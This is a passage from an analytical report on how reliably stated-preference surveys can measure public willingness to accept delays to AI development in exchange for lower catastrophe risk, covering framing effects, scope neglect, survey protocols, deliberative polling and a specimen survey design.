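A less sweeping explanation is that people have real feelings about an issue but no amount of money in mind. In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) argue that the dollar figures in contingent valuation surveys express attitudes (roughly, how strongly someone likes or dislikes something), much like the figures jurors choose for punitive damages. This would explain both preference reversals and scope neglect.

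It also fits the students who knew they preferred the keyboard to the trackball but did not know what either was worth to them. If the same is true of AI, surveys could reliably show that people fear a catastrophe more than a delay, or care more about one kind of harm than another. The tradeoff rate would be unreliable, because it requires people to turn a feeling into a number.

### Whether people can discover what they prefer

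Plott's discovered preference hypothesis is more optimistic. It holds that people do have underlying preferences but express them poorly when a task is new. With practice, feedback and real incentives, they discover what they want and their answers become stable. The smaller gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay among experienced people supports this view.

If people discover their preferences with practice, as Plott proposes, those who start from different anchors should end up with similar answers, whereas if they invent their preferences, the answers may stay different however much practice they get. Ariely and colleagues found that the anchor still influenced people's answers after they had heard the unpleasant noise many times. Repeated trading has also closed the gap between WTA and WTP for ordinary goods but not for reductions in health risk. Plott's account therefore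 seems more convincing for familiar purchases than for AI catastrophes, which nobody can experience repeatedly to learn how much they mind them.

Researchers can also check for stability by asking the same people the same question months later. Such test-retest studies of contingent valuation have usually found fairly stable averages, but an average can hide a lot of individual change. Suppose 80% of people accept a 10-year delay to AI in each of two surveys. If everyone has a fixed view, they will all give the same answer twice. If everyone answers at random with an 80% chance of saying yes, 64% will say yes both times and 4% will say no both times, so 68% will still repeat their answer. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know how many individuals changed their answers.

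Identical answers on a retest would not settle the debate. If Kahneman and colleagues are right, a person with a stable attitude may give the same dollar figure each time without having a stable tradeoff rate. People may also repeat their first answer from memory. A retest is more informative if it changes an irrelevant feature of the question, such as the anchor, because a real preference should stay the same despite both that change and the passage of time.

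### Hausman against Carson

Hausman and Carson argued over these results in the same issue of the Journal of Economic Perspectives. Carson had led the economic part of the government's damage assessment for the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and Hausman had edited a book of research from a conference that Exxon organised. Carson's team estimated from a survey that Americans would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. Hausman and two colleagues put the direct loss from cancelled recreation at about $4 million.

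Diamond and Hausman had already blamed the failures on an absence of preferences rather than poor survey technique in *Contingent Valuation* (1994). If they are right, a better questionnaire cannot help. In 2012 Hausman concluded that contingent valuation studies should have "zero weight in public decision-making" until they overcome their long-standing problems. Legislators and appointed experts would make the decisions without these studies.

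Carson replies that many of the same anomalies occur in markets. Students failed an adding-up test with coffee and pizza, and car dealers routinely sell people extras they had not planned to buy. Economists don't conclude from this that sales figures are useless. Carson also argues that leaving a good out of an analysis often amounts to valuing it at zero, which is rarely correct for something the public cares about.

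The comparison with markets is a good answer to anyone who treats prices as a perfect standard, but it is weaker support for letting survey answers guide regulation. A shopper who overpays for a keyboard bears the cost and can choose differently next time, while a government that relied on a survey skewed by anchoring would impose the error on everyone. Ariely and colleagues drew the more worrying conclusion that market demand may not reveal people's true preferences either.

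Hausman's remedy is weakened by the fact that legislators and experts are also open to framing. A legislator who ignores a careful survey may still be influenced by a headline from an opinion poll that offered no alternatives. *From Hopeless to Curious* (Haab, Interis and colleagues, 2013) accuses Hausman of reviewing the evidence selectively, but does not claim to settle the debate in the method's favour. For a decision about AI, it seems more sensible to ask whether a particular conclusion holds under reasonable changes to the question than to accept or reject every survey answer.

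### The same delay in two frames

Delay is especially easy to frame in different ways, because nobody has agreed on a normal pace for AI development. A survey could offer SARA's choice between a 5% risk now and a 0.5% risk after 10 years in either of these ways:

| | Delay as a cost of safety | Delay as the normal pace |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Advanced AI arrives now, with a 5% risk | Advanced AI arrives in 10 years, with a 0.5% risk |
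| Proposal | Wait 10 years to cut the risk to 0.5% | Release it now and raise the risk to 5% |
| What the answer measures | How long people would wait to remove risk | How much time people would need to save to accept more risk |

Both versions offer the same two final outcomes, but the first measures willingness to pay, in years instead of dollars, and the second measures willingness to accept. Someone might wait up to 2 years for each percentage point of risk removed, but need AI to arrive at least 6 years sooner for each point added. In the first version, they would wait at most 9 years to remove 4.5 points of risk, so they would reject the 10-year delay. In the second, they would need AI at least 27 years sooner to accept the same 4.5 points, so they would also reject early release. They would therefore choose AI now in one survey and AI in 10 years in the other.

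Such a person may also favour whatever the survey presents as the status quo. But the status quo for AI is ambiguous. It could mean that companies continue to develop more powerful systems, or that the world keeps the systems it has today.

According to *Gain and loss domains and the choice of welfare measure*, the right welfare measure depends largely on whether people take the state before or after a change as their reference. A survey can find out which state people use, but it can't settle who holds the rights. Hammitt (2015), in *Implications of the WTP-WTA Disparity for Benefit-Cost Analysis*, suggests that when some people benefit and others bear the costs, asking directly whether the benefits justify the harms is more useful than arguing about valuation measures. This seems right for AI, where a company's shareholders and first customers could gain from an early release that puts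 everyone at risk.

### Why some people refuse every risk

Answers such as "no risk is acceptable" are also ambiguous. Suppose a survey offers large benefits from AI in return for a 1% chance of catastrophe, and three people refuse. They may have quite different reasons:

| Reason for refusing | Example | What might change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Protest against the question | "Companies have no right to profit from putting us in danger" | A public body controls the release |
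| Simple rule | "I always pick the lower number" | A description that makes the lost benefits easier to notice |
| Real refusal to trade | "No benefit could justify gambling with everyone's life" | Nothing the survey could offer |

Researchers often exclude protest answers because they don't reveal how much the person values the good. Excluding them can change the result. Suppose 50 of 100 respondents accept the bargain and 50 refuse, 15 of them in protest. Support is 50% if the researcher counts the protesters as refusals, but 59% if the researcher leaves them out and counts only the other 85 people. If all 15 protesters would accept once a public body was in control, support would be 65%.

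None of these treatments is clearly correct. The protesters object to who controls the technology and who profits from it, and a government could act on that objection. Excluding them also leaves a sample more comfortable with the survey's premise than the public is.

Respondents who choose by a simple rule cause a different problem, because their answers look like strong preferences in the data. Leamer and Lustig (2017) argue that a credible analysis of a stated preference survey has to allow for respondents who don't weigh costs against benefits. But the estimates then vary with the rules the researcher includes in the model, and adding more rules would widen the range of estimates.

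People can also have different reasons for a real refusal to trade. A researcher could offer a package in which AI brings a 1% risk of catastrophe but removes a 2% risk of an equally deadly pandemic. Someone who puts survival above everything should accept, since the total risk falls. Someone who thinks it is wrong for developers to impose any such risk may still refuse. Both would have rejected the original bargain, but they would disagree about using AI to prevent other disasters.

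### When beliefs replace the survey's figures

Survey answers also mix what people value with what they believe, because people who doubt the survey's probabilities may use their own. This can even make the person who cares less about safety look like the more cautious one, as in this example with SARA's choice of a 10-year delay to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%:

| | First respondent | Second respondent |
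|---|---|---|
| Delay they would accept per percentage point | 10 years | 1 year |
| Risk they believe AI poses now | 1% | 15% |
| Risk they believe would remain after the delay | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Longest delay they would accept | 9 years | 13.5 years |
| Answer to the 10-year delay | No | Yes |

The first respondent values each point of risk reduction ten times as highly as the second does, but rejects the delay because they think there is little risk to remove. A researcher who assumed that both had accepted the survey's figures would wrongly conclude that the first would wait less than 2.2 years per point and the second at least that long.

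Friedman, in *Priorities for Preventive Action*, separated beliefs from values in a survey of 3,000 Americans about 100 life-threatening risks. For each pair of risks, respondents said which killed more Americans, which was more unfair to its victims, which the government had more responsibility to reduce and which deserved more public spending. They were well informed about deaths, as their rankings had a correlation of 0.82 with the actual figures and they answered 72% of the comparisons correctly.

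But perceived harm did little to explain their spending priorities, which were three to four times as strongly associated with unfairness and government responsibility. Terrorism ranked third for spending even though respondents placed it 51st for deaths, close to bicycle accidents and tornadoes. An analyst who looked only at deaths might have concluded that people were misinformed about terrorism, when they mostly had other reasons for caring about it.

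The associations suggest that some apparent framing effects are reasonable. If one survey describes an AI catastrophe as an unforeseeable accident and another blames a company that ignored warnings, the second is more unfair even if the number of deaths is the same. Someone who answers the two surveys differently may still have a stable view about who deserves protection. The associations don't prove that values determine priorities, however, since people may describe a risk as unfair because they already want the government to act on it.

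People's accuracy about ordinary risks may not extend to AI. Friedman argues that people learn which dangers are common partly by seeing who around them gets hurt, and nobody can learn about the chance of an AI catastrophe that way.

### How the question changes stated beliefs

A researcher could respond to this problem by asking people how likely they think a catastrophe is, but those answers also depend on how the question is asked. In June 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,407 US adults and asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the average answer was 26%. In its April survey, which used a verbal scale, an estimated 66% of adults called extinction from AI "not at all likely".

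Part of the difference comes from the choice of average. The median answer in June was 15%, the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would have answered exactly zero. A minority of high answers pulled up the mean. Some of those may have come from people who had no idea and picked a round number. If one person in ten wrote 50% for that reason, those answers would add 5 percentage points to the mean. Many people who answered 1% might have chosen "not at all likely" on a verbal scale.

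The time horizon changed as well. The April survey, which Rethink Priorities (2023) describes in a separate report, asked about the next 10 and 50 years. In that survey, 9% of adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% thought so for 50 years. Someone could therefore consistently have called extinction unlikely in April and given a fairly high percentage for 2100 in June. Comparing the two surveys doesn't isolate the effect of format, though the longer horizon probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

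Another survey gives more reason for doubt. Coleman and colleagues found that the median American put the chance of human extinction from any cause this century at 5%. The June median for AI alone was three times as high, although one cause cannot be more likely than all causes together. The surveys sampled different people at different times, but people may also give a higher figure when a question names a single vivid threat.

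The description of AI seems to matter too. When Rethink Priorities asked in April whether AI would do more good or harm, 48% expected more good. In a Monmouth University poll three months earlier, 9% did. Monmouth described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have made people imagine something more threatening, but it also offered fewer answer options.

Other results were much less sensitive to wording. Support for a pause on some AI research was 51% in the Rethink Priorities survey, which briefly presented both sides, and 58% to 61% in YouGov polls with different wordings. Opposition never exceeded 25%. A government could be fairly confident that more people supported a pause than opposed one that spring, but not that the 26% figure meaningfully reflected how likely the public thought extinction was.

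### Learning, persuasion and noise

People who change their answers may have learned something rather than invented their answers. At Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares gave a short talk arguing that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction, then had a conversation with the moderator, Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares how likely audience members thought it was, before and after the event, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

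Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 61% gave the same answer both times, 33% gave a higher answer the second time and 7% gave a lower one. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which overstates the change, since the mean rose by only about 6 percentage points. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so its views are weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

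Noise alone should move about as many people down as up, but 29 people moved up and 6 moved down. If noise accounts for all 6 downward moves and a similar number of upward ones, the event raised the estimates of about 23 people, or a quarter of the sample. But the study had no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker even though the survey was anonymous.

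A systematic change could still be persuasion rather than learning. The largest shift was among the 15 people who knew a little about the subject, 60% of whom raised their estimates, as one would expect if they were hearing the arguments for the first time. But if they were learning what experts already knew, their estimates should have moved towards the experts'. Instead, people at all levels of familiarity gave similar estimates before the event, and afterwards the less familiar gave higher ones than the more familiar. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered theirs. With so few experts this is weak evidence, but it suggests that one event can leave newcomers more alarmed than people who have studied the subject for longer.

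To separate learning from persuasion, researchers could give one group the case for caution first and another the case for speed first, then give each group the other case. If the groups end up with similar answers, the information probably mattered more than the order. If each group stays close to the first argument it heard, that argument worked much like an anchor.

The Harvard survey measured beliefs, and a change in belief can alter a person's choices without altering their values. For example, a person might be willing to accept 2 years of delay per percentage point of risk removed and think a safety rule would halve the risk. If they believe the risk is 4%, they will accept a delay of up to 4 years. If new evidence convinces them that it is 10%, they will accept up to 10 years at the same tradeoff rate. But if they still believe the risk is 4% and accept 10 years only because an earlier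 question mentioned a 20-year delay, the new answer gives no further information about the danger or their values.

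## Survey protocols that make answers more reliable

Many of the surveys that produced bad answers were hurried, vague or easy to ignore, so better procedures should prevent some of the errors. The best-known rules come from the panel that NOAA appointed after the *Exxon Valdez* spill to advise on whether surveys could help courts set damages for oil spills. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) concluded that a careful survey could be the starting point for a court's decision but should not determine the damages on its own.

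The panel put the burden of proof on the survey's designers. It would judge a survey unreliable if many people declined to take part, if answers varied too little with the size of the damage, or if respondents misunderstood the task or did not believe the scenario. It would do the same if respondents could not explain their votes by referring to the cost or value of the programme.

Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2017), in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, revised these rules to reflect two decades of further research. MARBEFES (2026), a guide to designing such surveys, still refers readers to their work. The main differences are:

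| Question | 1993 panel | 2017 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| How should researchers reach people? | Usually face to face | Whatever suits the study, with caution about telephone interviews |
| Should people say what they would pay or what they would accept? | What they would pay | It depends on the decision, though payment is often easier to measure |
| Should the question be a referendum? | Yes | Where a public vote is plausible |
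| Should people be able to give no answer? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| What if answers respond too little to scope? | The survey is unreliable | Weigh it with the other evidence |

The 2017 guidance also covers choice experiments, which the panel did not consider.

The change on scope matters most for AI. Johnston and colleagues argue that no single test should determine whether a survey is valid, partly because people's market choices fail some of the same tests. That seems right for judging the method as a whole. But the panel's stricter rule is better if a regulator wants to know how many years of delay people would accept per percentage point of risk, because good focus groups cannot make up for answers that stay the same when the percentage changes.

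### Writing the scenario

Researchers start with focus groups to learn how people interpret the questions. If people disagree about what "AI catastrophe" means, the researchers can rewrite the description before it affects any results. Johnston and colleagues recommend at least four to six groups, and more for unfamiliar subjects. People in a group influence each other, so researchers also interview people individually. They then run a pilot survey, which can reveal problems such as costs that are too low to make anyone say no. Participants at every stage should be the kinds of people the final survey will cover, since students may understand a question that confuses other people.

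The scenario has to explain what will happen without the policy, how the policy works and what it will change. Words such as "high" and "low" are too vague unless the survey defines them. A survey about AI might describe a licensing agency that withholds permission for more capable systems until they pass certain safety tests. It should also specify whether other countries would follow the same rule. Otherwise some respondents will assume that foreign companies would carry on, and will reject the delay as pointless.

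Respondents may still doubt a detailed scenario. Arrow and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks that "authorities almost always put too good a face on these things". This person would value a worse problem than the one the survey describes. Researchers can detect such doubts by asking afterwards whether respondents believed the scenario, but they cannot make respondents believe it.

Any payment should be specific and compulsory. Johnston and colleagues advise stating who pays, how much, how often, for how long and by what means. An income tax is a poor choice if many respondents don't pay it, and people can reduce what they pay in sales tax by buying less. A general rise in the cost of living or a delay is harder to avoid. The survey should also explain how the votes would affect the decision, because one experiment found higher values when the survey left this out.

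A choice experiment needs an option to keep the present policy. Without one, someone who dislikes both packages has to pick the less bad one, and the researcher may mistake this for support. The "no answer" option that the panel wanted instead lets people decline to choose. Later studies of single yes-or-no votes found that including this option made little difference, because people who chose "no answer" tended to vote no when it was unavailable. Researchers don't yet know whether this is also true of choice experiments.

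The panel also wanted surveys to remind people that money spent on one programme is unavailable for others. Someone who offers $100 for safety might offer less after thinking about what they would have to give up. A survey about delay could likewise list the medical treatments and other benefits that people would have to wait for. But a long list could push people towards faster release, so researchers should test more than one version.

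The panel also suggested comparing each new oil spill with a few standard spills that experts had already valued. Market researchers had found surveys better at measuring relative than absolute demand. For AI, a survey could ask whether people would pay more or less for a safety rule than for a familiar pandemic preparation programme. The answers might show which one people value more, even if nobody could put a reliable dollar value on either. Putting a dollar value on the AI rule would still require a reliable one for the pandemic programme.

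### Helping people understand small risks

Some respondents cannot compare the probabilities a survey gives them. In one American survey about mortality risks, 32% did not know that 5 in 100,000 is smaller than 1 in 10,000, according to a paper in the Environmental Law Institute's 1999 workshop volume. The paper reports that using the same denominator throughout largely avoids this problem.

Pictures can also make answers more reliable. Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001), in *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, tested three visual aids in a survey about side-impact air bags. A preliminary version in the same Environmental Law Institute volume describes the experiment in detail. The researchers recruited 1,456 Americans by dialling random telephone numbers, posted them materials and called back one to three weeks later, completing 1,104 interviews.

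In half of the questionnaires, an air bag would cut the annual risk of dying in a car crash from 2.0 to 1.5 in 10,000. In the other half, it would cut the risk from 2.5 to 1.5 in 10,000, twice the reduction. Each person saw only one version, so this was an external scope test. The interviewer asked whether the person would buy the air bag at a certain price, then asked again at a higher price after a yes or a lower price after a no. After the first 129 interviews, the researchers added higher prices because the original ones were too low.

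They also randomly assigned people to four groups. One group received no visual aid. Two groups received a risk ladder, on which each rung represented a higher annual risk. The ladders included familiar comparisons, such as a 1.5 in 100,000 chance of dying in a fire, and showed how many people would die in a community of a given size. One ladder had a linear scale and the other a logarithmic one, which leaves more room to show differences between very small risks. The last group received a large sheet with 25,000 dots and comparisons to explain that number, such as that 25,000 days is roughly the time from birth to age 70.

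These are the preliminary results, with median payments and scope elasticities calculated from the published estimates:

| Visual aid | People | Median payment, smaller cut | Median payment, larger cut | Ratio | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 277 | $233 | $257 | 1.10 | 0.14 |
| Linear ladder | 288 | $279 | $383 | 1.37 | 0.46 |
| Logarithmic ladder | 264 | $207 | $342 | 1.65 | 0.72 |
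| Dots | 275 | $159 | $306 | 1.92 | 0.94 |

A ratio of 2 would mean that payments rose in proportion to the risk reduction. The ratio for the dots was close to 2, and the result for the logarithmic ladder was also statistically consistent with proportionality. In the preliminary analysis, people who used the linear ladder did not respond significantly to the size of the reduction. In the published version they did, though less than proportionally. Without a visual aid, the response was not significant in either version.

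This is one of the most encouraging results in the field, because a simple change to the questionnaire seems to have largely solved scope neglect. But the groups were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio with dots runs from about 1.3 to 2.9. The difference between the dots and no visual aid also falls just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. The experiment is therefore better evidence that visual aids help than that dots work better than a logarithmic ladder.

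That study also involved only a twofold difference in risk and a familiar product that protects its buyer, whereas a survey about AI would ask about an unfamiliar danger to everyone. Dots could clearly show the difference between a 5% and a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, with 500 or 50 red dots out of 10,000, but they could not make anyone believe the figures. Visual aids also don't always produce proportional answers, and the grid of squares in the Hamilton survey did not.

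Practice questions can show whether people have understood, but excluding those who fail may not help. According to *Cognitive Ability and Scale Bias in the Contingent Valuation Method*, Hammitt and Graham found that keeping only people who correctly answered a question about probability did not change scope sensitivity. People who were more confident in their answers did come closer to what theory predicts.

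### Encouraging honest answers

The most popular way to reduce hypothetical bias is cheap talk, a short script that tells people the choice is hypothetical and that respondents often exaggerate in such surveys, then asks them to answer as if the payment were real. *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, 2025) reviewed 172 articles on cheap talk because its effectiveness remained uncertain. In one experiment with voluntary contributions, cheap talk seemed to remove the bias only among people who faced higher payments.

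Cheap talk's warning about exaggeration may also lead honest respondents to reduce their offers, so lower answers are not necessarily more accurate. Cheap talk can also weaken respondents' belief that the survey matters. Johnston and colleagues advise against scripts that make a survey seem less consequential, and note that cheap talk draws attention to a package's cost more than to its other features.

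Before a survey, researchers can ask people to sign an oath to tell the truth. The oath may work mainly by making people more committed and attentive, but economists don't know exactly how it changes answers. Some researchers exclude people who refuse to sign. In a survey about AI, that could remove people who distrust institutions, who may also have distinctive views about who should control the technology.

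After respondents vote, a certainty question asks those who voted yes how sure they are, for example on a scale from 1 to 10. Researchers can then count the less certain ones as no. The result depends heavily on the cutoff. Suppose 80% of respondents vote for a delay, but only 62% vote for it with a certainty of at least 7, and 41% with a certainty of at least 9. The delay keeps its majority with a cutoff of 7 but loses it with a cutoff of 9. Researchers have no data on real choices about AI catastrophe that would show which cutoff is right.

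A consequentiality script explains who paid for the survey and how the results will be used. It gives people a reason to answer honestly without telling them which way to adjust their answers. Johnston and colleagues consider a consequential survey with a compulsory payment the most promising of these approaches. They knew of no research on combining the approaches in one survey.

The script also has to be true, so this safeguard is weaker for the global decisions with the largest risks than for local ones.

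### Catching careless and inconsistent answers

Surveys can identify careless respondents by including a choice between two packages, one of which is worse in every respect. People who click at random will choose the better package half the time, so if 6% of respondents choose the worse one, about 12% were probably answering at random.

This check is easy to get wrong in a survey about AI because some people would welcome a longer delay. A more reliable design gives both packages the same delay and makes one riskier and more expensive.

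Another check is to repeat one of the choices later in the survey with the packages swapped between the left and right sides of the screen. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, use the repeated choice to correct the results for random answers. They reran eight prominent conjoint studies and found that a large part of the variation in people's answers was effectively noise.

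The correction assumes that each answer has some probability *e* of being the opposite of what the respondent prefers. Two answers to the same question match if both are right or both are wrong:

share of matching answers = (1 − *e*)² + *e*²

If 82% of people give the same answer twice, *e* is 10%. Random errors pull every result towards 50%, and the researcher can reverse this:

corrected share = (observed share − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

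If the SARA survey had this error rate, correcting for it would raise the survey's 80% support for a 10-year delay to 87.5%. The correction also divides the average effect of each attribute by 0.8, so a 12-point effect would become 15 points. It doesn't change which side has the majority or the ratio between two effects.

The formula works less well when some people are much more careless than others. Suppose half of respondents answer carefully and 80% of them favour a package, while the other half click at random. Overall support will be 65%, and 75% of people will give the same answer when asked twice. The formula then gives a corrected figure of 71%, compared with 80% among the careful respondents. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes them look more reliable than they are. Someone who is torn between two packages may change their answer without having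 made a mistake.

The most useful check for a tradeoff rate is still an external scope test. Researchers should decide in advance how they will analyse it and what would count as failure. Otherwise they can try different equations or remove different outliers until the survey passes. Johnston and colleagues mention proposals for researchers to publish a detailed analysis plan before they see the data. Researchers can still explore the data afterwards, as long as they say which results were planned.

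The plan can also include a retest some months later, with an irrelevant feature changed, such as the delay in the opening question.

### Deliberation

Few people have thought about how much delay they would accept for a lower risk, and a 20-minute survey gives them little chance to think it through. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer a survey, read briefing materials, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab used this method to ask people in four countries how chatbots should behave. A citizens' assembly usually involves fewer people over a longer period and ends with joint recommendations.

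A deliberative poll measures tradeoffs better than an assembly because each person still answers privately. An assembly's recommendation may be well reasoned, but it does not show how many members would have accepted a longer delay. Both methods measure what people might think after studying the question, which can differ considerably from what the public thinks now, so a government that follows the result may still face public opposition.

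The main worry about deliberative polls is that the organisers can steer the result through the briefing materials and the choice of experts. At the Harvard event in March 2026, a third of the audience raised their estimate of AI extinction risk after one talk and discussion. A deliberative poll that opened with the benefits of AI might have moved people in the other direction.

To address a similar problem in court cases, the NOAA panel suggested that both sides approve the critical parts of a survey in advance, and that an arbitrator or further experiments settle any disagreements. For AI, a developer and a safety organisation could agree on the questions, and each could write half of the briefing and check the other half for errors. The organisers could then vary which side's case each group hears first. They would also need a comparison group that answers both surveys without deliberating,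 to separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of changes in the news.

Discussion also makes answers statistically dependent, because one persuasive person can influence a whole group. Suppose 300 people deliberate in groups of 12, and the correlation between answers within a group is 0.1. Their answers contain about as much information as those of 143 people surveyed independently. That is enough to detect a large change of opinion but not to estimate a tradeoff rate precisely.

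### Who is answering

Most online surveys use opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to answer surveys, usually for a small reward. Researchers can select or weight the sample to match the population by age, sex and education, but this does not correct for differences they cannot observe. For example, people who enjoy online surveys may be unusually comfortable with technology, and recruiting more of them would not remove that bias.

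It is better to draw addresses at random and mail invitations to an online survey, which Johnston and colleagues describe as common practice in high-quality surveys. People can still decline, and those who worry about AI may be keener to take part. Suppose 20% of the people invited respond, and 80% of them accept a delay. True support could be anywhere from 16%, if everyone who didn't respond would refuse the delay, to 96%, if they would all accept it. It is almost certainly between these extremes, but researchers can't tell where from the survey alone. They can look for clues by comparing people who responded at once with those who needed several reminders.

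AI agents that can answer surveys are a newer threat. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built one that responds as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. AI has improved a lot since then, so researchers should assume that anyone who wants to earn rewards or distort a poll can do the same.

The checks for careless humans don't stop such agents. An AI agent can avoid the worse package and give the same answer twice, so the correction for random error would treat it as an exceptionally reliable respondent. Posting invitations to real addresses prevents one person from entering thousands of times, but a recipient could still ask a chatbot to fill in the survey. The NOAA panel preferred face-to-face interviews, which few researchers adopted because of the cost. AI agents are a new reason to use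 them, although people may give answers they expect the interviewer to approve of.

Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed each participant for two hours and gave the transcript to a model. The model predicted participants' answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, got worse results when they gave a model only a short description of each person. The averages were often close to those of a real survey, but the answers varied less than real respondents' answers, and the same instructions produced different results a few months later.

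Newer models may do better on both tests. But researchers can only confirm that a simulation is accurate by comparing it with human answers, and very few people have answered questions about trading AI risk against delay. Too little variation in the simulated answers would be a serious flaw here, because it would hide the minorities who refuse every risk or care little about safety. The companies that train the models also have a conflict of interest, since they have a stake in what the public is willing to accept.

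Models are more useful for preparing a survey. They can point out ambiguous wording or draft descriptions for researchers to check. Brauner's software uses a language model to suggest attributes, though Brauner warns researchers not to adopt the suggestions uncritically. The software can also turn a table of attributes into a short written scenario, and it saves the instructions and the resulting text so others can see exactly what respondents read.

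### A specimen protocol

The following design is for a government that wants to know how much delay its citizens would accept for a lower risk of AI catastrophe. After the focus groups and pilot, the researchers would use packages with these attributes:

| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe before 2100 | 5%, 4%, 2% or 1% |
| Deaths if it happens | A tenth of humanity, or everyone |
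| Delay to systems more capable than today's | None, 5, 15 or 40 years |
| Cost to the household | Nothing, $50, $200 or $600 a year |
| Who enforces the safety rule | Companies, the national government or an international body |

The survey has to measure the risk over a period longer than the longest delay. If it asked about the next 20 years, a 40-year delay could seem to remove the risk just by postponing it. Respondents would first answer a practice question and get feedback. Every package would then show its risk as red dots among 10,000.

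The researchers would invite people by post and randomly assign 5,200 respondents to four groups:

| Group | People | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Small cut | 1,200 | One vote on a delay that cuts the risk from 5% to 4% |
| Large cut | 1,200 | One vote on a delay that cuts the risk from 5% to 1% |
| Reversed frame | 1,200 | One vote on an earlier release that raises the risk from 1% to 5% |
| Choice experiment | 1,600 | Eight choices between packages, plus one repeated choice and one with a clearly worse package |

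In the first three groups, each person would see one difference in timing, chosen at random from 1, 5, 15 and 40 years. The household cost, the number of deaths and the enforcer would stay the same. Comparing the small-cut and large-cut groups would provide the external scope test. The choice experiment would estimate the value of the other attributes, with an option to keep the present policy alongside every pair.

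Afterwards, everyone would explain their vote, say whether they believed the scenario and estimate the risk themselves. The researchers would survey 600 people again three months later. Before collecting any data, they would publish the questionnaire, the analysis plan and these rules:

| Check | Rule | Consequence of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | At least 90% can tell which of two dot pictures shows the higher risk | Report no numerical results |
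| Scope | The 95% confidence interval for the elasticity lies entirely above 0.5 | Report no tradeoff rate |
| Careless answers | Fewer than 10% choose the clearly worse package | Report no results from the choice experiment |
| Consistency | At least 75% repeat their answer to the same choice | Report no results from the choice experiment |
| Framing | The same side has a majority in the large-cut and reversed-frame groups | Report that the majority depends on the frame |
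| Protests | The majority is the same whether protest votes count as refusals or not at all | Report both figures and claim no majority |
| Belief | The tradeoff rate changes by less than a factor of two without the people who rejected the survey's figures | Report no tradeoff rate |

The scope rule follows from how much error the government can tolerate, which this government has decided is up to a factor of two. At an elasticity of 0.5, people would accept only twice the delay for a cut four times as large. If the median person would wait 8 years for a one-point cut and 16 years for a four-point cut, the delay they accept per point falls from 8 years to 4.

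With 1,200 people in each group, the margin of error on the elasticity would be roughly 0.2 if support for the delay falls steadily from about 80% at 1 year to 20% at 40 years. The survey would therefore need an estimate of about 0.7 to pass, which corresponds to a delay of 8 years for the small cut and 21 years for the large one. An elasticity somewhat above 1 would not be a failure, because people may mind the fortieth year of a delay less than the first.

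The other thresholds are matters of judgment, but fixing them in advance prevents researchers from choosing ones that their results happen to pass. A survey that fails the scope rule could still show that most people accept a particular package, if it passes the checks on understanding, framing and protests.

### Biases that remain

No protocol can remove hypothetical bias from a survey about AI catastrophe, and researchers can't measure the bias without real choices to compare the answers with. Arrow and colleagues thought no automatic correction was possible even for surveys about oil spills. A compulsory cost, a truthful script and a certainty question may reduce the bias, but researchers would not know how much was left.

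Respondents will also continue to doubt the survey's figures. Researchers can ask them what they believe the risk is and adjust for their answers, but someone who has just voted against a delay may report a low risk to justify the vote. The stated belief would then be partly a result of the vote and couldn't fully explain it.

The reversed frame can reveal a gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept, but it can't show which of the two the government should use.

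Finally, even a survey by post misses people who never respond. If they don't respond because they distrust the government or the companies that build AI, they may also be less willing to believe that a delay would make AI safer. Weighting the sample by age and education would not correct for the absence of their views.

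## Which AI deployment decisions the results can support

Even a survey that passes every check will contain some error, so its value depends on how much error a decision can tolerate. A government or an AI developer could use public answers about risk in four ways:

| Use | What the survey has to get right | Need for a tradeoff rate |
|---|---|---|
| Showing which concerns matter | Which issues people care about | None |
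| Ranking policies | Which of two described policies more people prefer | None, if the survey describes the actual policies |
| Setting a maximum acceptable risk | The level at which people would refuse, given the benefits on offer | Indirect, because the limit depends on what people get in return |
| Supplying a number for cost-benefit analysis | How much people would give up for a cut of the size the policy achieves | Direct |

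One example of the first use is an exercise that the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran in June 2023. Participants compared pairs of statements about what would make AI safe for the public, and could add their own (Citizens Foundation, *AI Risk Prioritization*, 2023). OpenAI had agreed in advance to consider the results. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk, and worried about relying too much on technology that nobody understands. The report recommends that developers test for overreliance, which a company can do without knowing how many years of delay people would accept.

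Ranking policies takes more care, but a wide margin leaves room for error. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, voters preferred mandatory standards to a temporary ban by 66% to 21%. At least 23 of every 100 voters would have to switch sides to reverse that result. A government choosing between those two policies could reasonably rely on it, provided its standards resembled those in the survey question.

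The other two uses depend on amounts, which surveys measure much less reliably.

### Checking whether a decision survives error

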